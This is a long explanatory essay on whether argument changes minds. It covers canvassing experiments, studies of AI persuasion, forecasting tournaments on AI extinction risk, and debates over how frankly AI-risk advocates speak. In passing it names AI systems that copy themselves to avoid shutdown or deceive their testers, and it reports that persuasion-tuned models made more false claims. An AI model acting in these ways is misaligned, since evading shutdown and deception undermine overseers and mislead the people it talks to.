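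An appeal based on Singer's drowning child argument also increased donations in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020). Lindauer and Singer, who wrote the winning argument, both worked on this study, so it isn't independent confirmation. Still, the results suggest that some arguments work and others don't, and that Schwitzgebel's early failures were due to the arguments he tried rather than to a weakness of argument in general. But these experiments measured only one small decision made just after reading. Singer concludes that people should give for as long as others are in need, and a donation from a surprise bonus is weak evidence that anyone accepted that.

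### Deep canvassing

Political campaigners have tried to change moral attitudes on the doorstep with a different method, called deep canvassing. As well as giving reasons, the canvasser asks what the voter thinks, listens without criticising the answer, and exchanges stories about relevant experiences. A canvasser talking about trans people, for example, might ask the voter about a time when others judged them for being different.

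The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla helped expose an earlier canvassing study as fabricated, then ran their own. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), they reported on 501 voters in Miami who answered the door to a canvasser. Some talked for about ten minutes about trans people, and others talked about recycling. The first group became more favourable to trans people and remained so three months later. But the conversations combined several techniques, so the experiment couldn't show which of them worked.

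*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In one experiment, on unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers gave only arguments, while others gave the same arguments and also exchanged stories without judging the voter. A control group had an unrelated conversation. The arguments alone had no detectable effect, but the conversations with stories improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months.

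This effect is small. It would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 53rd. It is still larger than the effect of the arguments alone, and small changes can matter when a campaign talks to thousands of people.

The voters who exchanged stories also heard the arguments, so the experiment doesn't show that stories work on their own. Perhaps the stories made voters willing to consider reasons they would otherwise have dismissed, which would support McCormick's idea of beginning with listening rather than facts. But listening may not be what matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite a recent study in which adding high-quality, non-judgemental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive.

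A story can give a voter a reason to change their mind. A voter who believes that unauthorised immigrants don't work learns something from meeting one who works two jobs, though one person is a small sample. A voter who remembers being judged can compare that experience with an immigrant's and consider whether the comparison holds. But canvassers could also exchange equally sincere stories about crimes that immigrants had committed, and might move voters the other way. The change in voters' attitudes therefore shows that the method works, but not whether the new attitudes are more accurate than the old ones.

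### AI systems as persuaders

Conversations with AI systems let researchers test thousands of people while controlling what the persuader tries to do. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI system then argued with them over three rounds of messages. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's claims and judged over 99% true.

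Many psychologists had thought that people hold conspiracy theories to satisfy emotional needs and so can't be argued out of them. A follow-up by the same group changed the AI's instructions to test why the conversations had changed people's minds. The conversations became much less effective when the AI had to persuade people without facts and evidence. This is the best evidence so far that people can be moved by reasons, since most of the reasons the AI gave were accurate and removing them weakened the effect. But conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, so someone can stop believing that the government planned the attacks of 11 September without changing any moral principle.

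The same skill can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others titled *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*. If an AI can talk people into and out of a theory, its success in a particular conversation is little evidence of whether the theory is true.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments testing how well 19 AI models persuaded 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods had a larger effect than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual. Both methods worked by getting the models to supply more information. The researchers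 checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

In a 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. They arranged 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, most of which were about ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that among people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

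The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. The debaters didn't clearly improve when they were coached by the AI that had beaten them.

The AI's advantage apparently came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers forced the AI to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Sounding certain didn't explain the difference, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans.

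Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who said they had relied on facts. This seems to conflict with the canvassing experiment, but the researchers didn't assign the methods at random, and typing to a stranger is different from talking on a doorstep. The questions also differed, and facts may change opinions about a policy more than attitudes to a group of people.

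Participants were persuaded more when they heard more claims, whether or not the claims were accurate, so they responded to what looked like reasons but not more to good ones. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the average effect better than the number of accurate claims did. How much of what participants heard was false was barely related to whether they thought their partner had made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

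Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations also faded. An AI was about three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

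Few of these studies concern purely moral questions. One that does is *People Defer to AI Moral Advice, but Not Blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), which Hackenburg and colleagues cite as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance. Its title suggests that people's response was closer to Eleanor's reliance on her friend than to following an argument.

To find out whether good reasons change people's minds, experimenters would have to vary the reasons while keeping the conclusion the same. They could give one group a sound argument and another group an equally long and fluent argument with a false premise or a missing step. If both groups changed their views equally, the quality of the argument would have made no difference. The accuracy results come close to such a test for factual claims, and they are discouraging. None of these experiments tested moral premises this way,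 which would require the experimenters to agree first on which arguments were good.

In the meantime, someone whom an AI has just persuaded should treat it like the skilled advocate whose objections Ann couldn't fault. Suppose it can win over 48% of opponents when its side is right and 40% when its side is wrong. Being won over is then 1.2 times as likely when its side is right, which should raise a person's confidence in that side from 50% to only about 55%. The person would learn more by checking a few of its 37 claims or asking it to argue the opposite side.

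## What argument has and has not settled about AI risk

Debates about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity usually combine several questions. Some are factual, such as how capable AI systems will become and whether people will be able to control them. Others are moral, such as how much risk a company may impose on people who haven't agreed to it, and whether it would be a loss if machines replaced us.

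### What could settle each question

Events will settle how capable AI systems become, and people can record forecasts now and see whose come true. Tests can partly settle whether people can control these systems. A system that deceives its testers refutes the claim that no system would. But a system that behaves well in every test may still behave badly elsewhere, and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet.

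*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two sides don't, but nothing about the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer. If they ask how plausible it is that one will, 4/6 is reasonable. In the same way, someone who says that nobody has shown AI to be dangerous and someone who says that it might be dangerous may both be right.

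Evidence alone can't settle what risks a company may impose on others. Suppose everyone agreed that building a certain system had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people and a 99% chance of curing most diseases. Some would say that nobody may take such a risk without the consent of everyone at risk. Others would reply that delay also kills people who never agreed to it. Arguing from cases can help, as it did with Singer's pond. People who would allow the 1% risk have to say whether a laboratory could take the same risk with a virus, and those who would require consent for any risk have to explain why people may drive past pedestrians.

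It is even harder to settle whether it would be bad if people gradually stopped having children and machines took their place without violence. For someone who thinks that only conscious experience matters, the answer depends on whether the machines are conscious, and nobody knows how to find out. People who value human life in particular may consider it a loss however happy the machines are. Thinking through such cases shows people what their principles commit them to, but forecasts can't establish which principle is right.

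### Forecasters who did not persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought people together to argue about the factual questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first attempt in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. From June to October 2022, specialists in threats to humanity exchanged arguments with superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. By the end, neither group had changed the other's views much.

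Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for worrying about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried people who knew the subject well. The two groups debated online for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Every fortnight, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read background material and questioned experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

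At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six worried participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments were starting to respond to AI, so the debate can't account for all of this small change.

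The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, which were questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that even this answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

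A made-up example shows why good cruxes are rare. Suppose a worried person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. The worried person thinks there is a 50% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities, and would move to 40% if they did and 10% if they didn't. The sceptic puts the chance of a find at 10%, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. Their gap of 24 points would shrink to 9.5 if the testers found nothing, but grow to 34.5 if they found something. Taking 30%, the average of their two estimates, as the chance of a find, the expected gap is:

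0.3 × 34.5 + 0.7 × 9.5 = 17

If the two had agreed about how likely a find was, they could not have expected the gap between their forecasts to shrink, because each person's current forecast is already the average of the forecasts they expect to have later. So people can expect a crux to narrow their disagreement about 2100 only if they also disagree about 2030. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future.

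The two groups also agreed about some of the distant future. In 2023, both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome within a thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

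Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that large mammals often died out when humans arrived on a continent, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. But distrust of long arguments can't explain the sceptics' forecast by itself. If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is about 33%. To bring it down to 0.1%, each step would need a chance of about 25%. A sceptic who accepts that there are five steps should be able to say which ones are so unlikely.

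For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views can be reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind is evidence that something important has turned up. But if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, the whole group may keep its current view.

Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation of the 2022 result, which is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result could embarrass them for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. Their pattern of forecasts would also fit an honest belief that the danger will come late. The superforecasters don't have much extra authority either, because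 most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that could be checked within two years.

On the equal weight view, both groups should have moved much further. But averaging their final probabilities gives about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%, so even people determined to compromise would have had to argue about which average to use.

Scholars in other fields who collaborate with their opponents report more change in beliefs than the AI forecasters did. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. But some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters had mostly exchanged arguments.

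Writing the numbers down was still useful. As Karger points out in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, people at congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large they think it is. Numbers also let others check the forecasters. In 2022, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, which is a reason to trust them less about the pace of AI but is little evidence about whether AI would kill anyone. The forecasts of 2022 and 2023 are also now a record of what people thought around the time GPT-4 came out.

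The factual disagreement may also matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Even a 0.12% chance of killing eight billion people means 9.6 million expected deaths. So people whose forecasts never converge may still agree that nobody should take the risk.

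### The Munk Debate

In June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, held a debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and afterwards 64% did. The opponents won because victory went to the side that gained votes, although most of the audience still disagreed with them. The net change of three points doesn't show how many people changed their minds, since some may have moved in each direction.

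One viewer, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, complained that the speakers had talked past each other. LeCun said there was no existential risk because researchers would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that somebody would solve it. The viewer compared this to fires in a city, which the fire chief has to think about constantly even though they may not seem like much of a problem to an outsider because they seldom spread. The speakers also argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, though the motion set no date, and nobody would deny that a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 was an existential threat.

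The viewer also complained that all four speakers kept switching between whether the danger was real and what governments should do about it. People can combine answers to these two questions in unexpected ways. The viewer, for example, thought the risk was very large but weakly opposed a proposed ban on training the largest AI systems.

A firmer moderator could have prevented much of this confusion, but probably not the disagreement. The forecasters had barely converged even after eight weeks on a precisely defined question with a deadline.

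### Opponents who say benefits would not change their view

Some opposition to AI may not depend on forecasts. It may instead come from moral convictions, which *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes as attitudes that people experience as matters of objective right and wrong. People with such convictions tend to resist majority opinion and to be less tolerant of opposing views. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, examines how much opposition to AI comes from moral conviction.

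The researchers first analyzed the moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used roughly as much of it as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. These findings show how journalists wrote about AI, but not what their readers thought.

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, companionship and legal work. A minority opposed each use outright, ranging from 6% to 44%. Most of these opponents said their view would not depend on the consequences or scale of the practice, and applied universally. The researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days later to do a task in which using AI would help them. People whose earlier answers were one standard deviation more moralised used AI 42% less.

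An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that moral attitudes to AI come first and that people rationalise them later. The researchers had found that a single underlying attitude explained people's answers about different uses of AI better than separate concerns did, and that people with moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them. But someone who thinks AI companies took writers' and artists' work without permission has a reason to oppose every use of AI, and would show the same single attitude. She might also give practical reasons because she expects them to persuade more people.

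Opponents may also have doubted the question's premise. Royzman and colleagues found that people who were told that what Julie and Mark did was harmless didn't always believe it. Similarly, someone who says she would oppose AI lawyers "even if they proved beneficial" may not believe they could ever be beneficial.

A person who accepts that something has benefits and still objects to it isn't always failing to reason. In Cantarini's *Entrevista com Prof. Luciano Floridi, por Paola Cantarini*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi says that people can trade off privacy and safety against other things, but that no crisis could justify a single case of torture. Someone who holds this view has no reason to ask how useful the torture would be.

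A fairer test would change the facts that the objection relies on. If a person opposes AI art because companies used artists' work without consent, greater benefits shouldn't change her mind, but a system trained only on work that artists had agreed to share should. If she objects as strongly to that system, consent was not her whole reason. The survey questions were mainly about consequences and scale, so the answers can't distinguish people applying a principle from people who are merely disgusted.

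*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) has a similar limitation. Participants appealed to rules most often when they discussed AI schoolteachers (30% of their explanations) and AI lawyers (22%), the two uses they found least acceptable. They may have rejected these uses because of the rules, or looked for rules because they disliked the uses.

In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralise things. Such an objection is harder to defend than an absolute objection to torture, partly because torture is a single kind of act, whereas AI covers everything from spam filters to imitation lovers. An absolute objection to something narrower, such as building a system that its makers know they can't control, is easier to defend.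 It still needs support, since many people used to condemn homosexuality just as absolutely.

The study provides little evidence about people who fear extinction, because its questions were about everyday uses of AI. Some of these people respond to events. For example, three forecasters became less worried when governments began to act.

### Who refuses to debate AI

In his introduction to another essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Inzlicht complains that people hold strong opinions about AI that they sometimes refuse to examine. He adds that AI is a "normal technology" despite all the hype and doom. Many people who fear AI deny this, so he has taken a side in the debate he wants others to join. People on several sides of that debate avoid parts of it.

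Some critics of AI companies won't discuss extinction. Mitchell did discuss it in Toronto, but she also argued that even talking about it was a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias. Her claim that the debate does harm needs evidence that attention to extinction reduces attention to those problems. It also assumes the risk is low, because if AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, discussing that would hardly be a distraction. Inquiry hasn't settled that question in the critics' favour, since the median expert in 2022 gave extinction a 3% chance. The two sides also share enough to argue productively about it, as the forecasters did for eight weeks. Critics have a better case for a narrower refusal, such as declining to discuss extinction in a meeting about biased hiring software.

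Other people treat building advanced AI as something decent people don't do. In one online exchange, a researcher complained that a campaigner had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI company. His critics suspected him of speeding up AI with research that donors had funded to make it safer. He denied it, and said that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value for many of them. Another participant replied that the disagreement was no longer academic, because the researcher was now acting on his opinion. The participant added that philosophers may debate whether existence is bad, but that this is no reason to tolerate serial killers.

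That reply is right that a person can allow a debate and still oppose what one side is doing. But whether the researcher had misused anyone's money was a question of fact, and calling him a traitor didn't answer it. The refusal makes more sense as a sign of commitment. A campaigner who won't consider a job at an AI company shows her allies that a high salary wouldn't tempt her, like the player who leaves the envelope sealed. Her allies should still want her to look at evidence that a system is safe. She can reasonably treat it as settled that nobody may gamble with everyone's lives without their consent, just as Douglass did with the wrongness of slavery. But whether a particular system is such a gamble is a factual question, and the people who have studied it most closely disagree about the answer.

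Others are tired of defending themselves. *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must* (2026) is by a software developer who criticizes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and finds arguments about them upsetting. His first rule for anyone who wants to argue is "Maybe Don't". He won't listen to people who tell him to try a newer model or show him something impressive that a model did. He thinks that using these models probably loses people time on average, and one impressive result doesn't disprove that, just as a picture of a slot machine paying out doesn't show that gamblers make money.

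He refuses because arguing is a burden on him, as in the refusals Berenstain defends, though he doesn't claim to be oppressed. His refusal applies only to conversations with him, he has published his reasons elsewhere, and he will still discuss a specific point that someone thinks he got wrong. He seems to assume that he has heard the relevant arguments before. That assumption becomes riskier as the technology changes, because a newer model may save time where an older one wasted it. To reduce that risk, he could check new measurements now and then without arguing with anybody.

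People who like AI can also avoid an argument by reading the moralization study, deciding that their critics are only rationalising their feelings, and no longer answering them. Hitchcock resented similar treatment in Fogelin's account of abortion. If a critic drops three objections in turn as someone rebuts each one, that is some evidence that none of them was her real reason. But her fourth objection may still be a good one, whatever her motives.

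## Whether AI-risk advocates should state their beliefs plainly

Some people who fear AI will discuss it with anyone but leave out what worries them most. Suppose Priya, who advises legislators, thinks companies should stop building more powerful AI because it may kill everyone. She expects a senator to find this absurd, so she talks about terrorists using AI to make weapons and asks only for annual safety reports. She believes everything she tells him. Since 2023, people who share her fear have argued about whether this is prudent or dishonest.

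### Leahy and Alfour's argument

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, think it is dishonest. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) argue roughly as follows:

1. Many people who work on AI safety believe that progress towards AI as capable as humans ought to stop.
2. They think a stop is infeasible, so they support weaker measures in public and say little about stopping, for fear of losing influence.
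3. Their listeners conclude that these people consider the weaker measures good enough.
4. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false is lying.
5. Hiding it also makes the belief look rare and extreme, which raises the cost of stating it for everyone else.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to test its systems as they grow more powerful and to stop if it can't make them safe. Many safety researchers loudly endorsed these policies. When Leahy and Alfour called for an immediate stop, people told them they were in a minority even among those who worried about AI.

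The last step describes preference falsification, as in Havel's story of the greengrocer. An advocate who stays quiet because an opinion isn't respectable helps keep it from becoming respectable. Leahy and Alfour admitted that an honest speaker would suffer personally at first. But they thought well-known organisations and company employees could, by speaking up together, delay dangerous AI for much longer than any scaling policy would.

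### Whether anyone was hiding anything

The essay accused Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop these policies, of the "loudest silence". Christiano replied in the comments that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the danger would be smaller if the world built AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expected it to require clearer evidence of risk.

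Another commenter thought that many of the people accused of hiding this belief didn't hold it. He estimated that a regulator could reduce the risk to below 5% by requiring well-designed scaling policies, partly because these would stop development if it became too dangerous. He also thought that a pause in training larger systems might achieve little if companies kept making better chips. Someone with these opinions can support scaling policies without concealing anything.

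The argument depends on its first step, which readers could hardly check because Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations. An outsider can't tell whether a researcher who says nothing about stopping is afraid to mention it or doesn't want it. As a remedy, Leahy and Alfour suggested that anyone who wanted a stop could say so publicly.

Their definition of lying is also too broad. One commenter takes iron supplements once a week and seldom mentions it, so most people who meet him wrongly assume he doesn't take them, but he isn't lying to them. The test is whether the listener is relying on the speaker for the information left out. A senator who asks Priya how to make AI safe would want to know that she thinks annual reports won't make it safe.

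At a Senate hearing, a senator asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, about apocalyptic risks from AI and how soon they might arise. Matheny said he didn't know. Some commenters thought he had dodged the question, since they believed he took such risks seriously. Others pointed out that the senator had ended by asking about timing, and that Matheny could honestly say he didn't know when the risks might arise.

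One commenter wanted researchers to say how likely they thought a catastrophe was, but didn't want anyone to press them to call for a pause. He thought climate scientists had helped by saying that climate change was real, but that pressure on them to endorse drastic economic remedies had done harm. His position suits a researcher who is unsure what governments should do, but it doesn't help Priya, who is sure and is advising a senator on that question.

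### Habryka on hidden motives

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 dialogue about the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, talks with a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington. The former employee had once ranted much as Leahy and Alfour did, but had become more sympathetic to people who deal with governments. The former employee had heard secondhand that a congressional office had taken someone less seriously for mentioning extinction. Explaining how AI might take over also took a long time, and the explanation was many steps away from the policy they were recommending. They were often tempted to mention their main worry briefly and move on to terrorism.

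But the former employee thought that this gives officials a mistaken idea of what the speaker considers important. The tone misleads them too, because an adviser who talks calmly about balancing innovation and safety doesn't sound like someone who thinks everyone might die, even if each sentence is true. Officials who hear only this may mention catastrophe in their press releases without considering the drastic measures that the adviser thinks it requires.

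Habryka accepted that explaining the danger isn't always worth the trouble. He objected more strongly to advocates who asked friends to conceal their connection with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much work on AI risk. One of its best-known donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022 after a huge fraud. Habryka thought this gave the public a good reason to ask who in government belonged to the movement. He feared that officials would distrust everyone connected with it if they discovered that members had been hiding their links.

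This argument against concealment is stronger than the charge of lying because it doesn't depend on what counts as a lie. The senator can still judge Priya's arguments about terrorism on their merits if she leaves out her fear of extinction, but if she hides who pays her or who recommended her for the job, he loses information he would use to decide how far to trust her.

Habryka also alleged that Conjecture had asked LessWrong to delete criticism of OpenAI because the criticism would interfere with Conjecture's private dealings with AI companies. The former employee had heard a somewhat different account. If Habryka is right, Leahy and Alfour themselves put influence ahead of openness, but that does not weaken their argument.

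### Soares on courage

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks frankness is also more effective. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he claims that listeners adopt the speaker's attitude toward the danger. If Priya seems ashamed of her fear, the senator will treat it as shameful, but if she treats the danger as an obvious and serious problem, he is more likely to do the same.

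One piece of evidence was a dinner with an elected official. Soares had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and their boldest remarks were about how future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was much more worried that AI might improve itself, become far more capable than people and wipe them out, and said this could begin within three years.

The guests had clearly misjudged the official, but bluntness hadn't changed the official's mind, since the official already held this view. Soares adds that some people have told him politicians may just say what they think their supporters want to hear.

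Soares's other main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He acknowledges that the endorsements came from a selected group. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, though some praised the book in private. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of everyone they approached, but it "devolved into chaos". Their best record is of national security professionals. Of the roughly seven they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

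Five out of seven is impressive, but the sample is tiny. Even if the two authors had picked the seven at random, the share of such people who would praise the book could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. The praise does show that some serious people will publicly endorse an alarming claim, which matters to an advocate who assumed that nobody would.

Soares also advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill, to say much more about extinction. In his description, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that the bill had been too mild. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz objected to AI regulation because it would help China, and J. D. Vance because it would protect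 the largest companies from competitors. Neither was responding to a warning about extinction, and Soares thought that the bill gave them little reason to, because people who believed that everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

He accepts that the bill's fate doesn't settle the argument, because he and his friend each found a way to read it as support for what they already thought. He treats that outcome as about equally likely whichever of them is right. The remarks by Cruz and Vance are slightly better evidence, but opponents of a blunter bill could have said the same things.

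### The case against Soares

Some readers of Soares's essay doubted that advocates had been timid. One said that the people he knew who were involved with the bill were willing to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced so few constraints. He took the dinner as evidence about which beliefs officials will accept, not about how to express them. He thought opinion in Washington had changed almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him surprisingly well since the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates had spent those years making people more receptive. AI improved and advocates spoke up over the same period, so timing alone can't show which changed people's minds.

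Another critic doubted that bluntness was always honest. Someone who thinks AI has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe may also think that a badly designed ban would make things worse. He argued that such people can't honestly demand a stop without specifying what kind, and compared them to the Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah's regime had to end, and then got a replacement they hadn't wanted. Soares replied that people who put the risk at 25% and people who put it at 90% mostly agree that the present race is reckless, and should say that before discussing their differences.

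Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of courage. Soares explains in a footnote that by cowardice he means what people leave out, not their tone, and that a speaker who seems arrogant can cause a backlash. Priya could be courageous in his sense while speaking quietly and admitting that she might be wrong. But his claim that listeners take their cue from the speaker is about manner, while the endorsements and the bill mostly concern content. He could be right that officials are ready to hear about extinction even if a confident manner adds nothing.

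### Open letters and hunger strikes

Advocates have also made public statements that contain hardly any argument. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) quotes the statement in full.

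The sentence gave no reason to think that AI might cause extinction, so its value as evidence depended on who had signed. Executives don't usually warn people about their own products, so their signatures counted for more, as Nora's remark did among the cattle farmers. But anyone who suspected, like Vance, that regulation would protect the biggest companies could think the warning served those companies' interests.

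The sentence also left out how likely extinction was, so someone who thought the chance was 1% could sign it alongside someone who thought it was 90%. This helps explain why 70% of 1,001 American voters polled in July 2023 agreed with it, although only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a survey the following year. Leahy and Alfour could complain that such a statement shows that its signatories are worried but hides how much.

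The statement's effect is unclear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that internet searches for "AI extinction" peaked when it appeared. But they found almost no interest in "AI regulation" until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. Searches are a poor measure of influence on officials, who may have read the statement without searching for anything. Habryka thought that this statement and similar ones in 2023 had finally moved policy after years of caution. He also offered the rival explanation that nobody would have listened before ChatGPT and GPT-4.

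In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could develop it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. A short preamble listed dangers, from unemployment to extinction, without arguing that they were real. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry. The variety of signatories suggests they weren't just following one political party, though few had any expertise in AI. Companies went on developing more capable AI systems.

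A month earlier, Guido Reichstadter had begun a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, calling on the company to stop. Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind's office in London, asking its chief executive to say that the company would stop developing the most advanced AI if its competitors did too. DeepMind would not have had to stop alone, just as people who sign a letter that is published only with enough signatures don't have to speak out alone. The strikes ended without either company agreeing.

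A hunger strike is good evidence that the strikers are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because people have starved themselves for many causes, some of them mistaken. A passer-by who learned how strongly the strikers felt still needed a reason to share their fear. The strike was close to what Rawls calls witnessing, except that the strikers also made a demand.

### Tests of messages about AI risk

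In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups.

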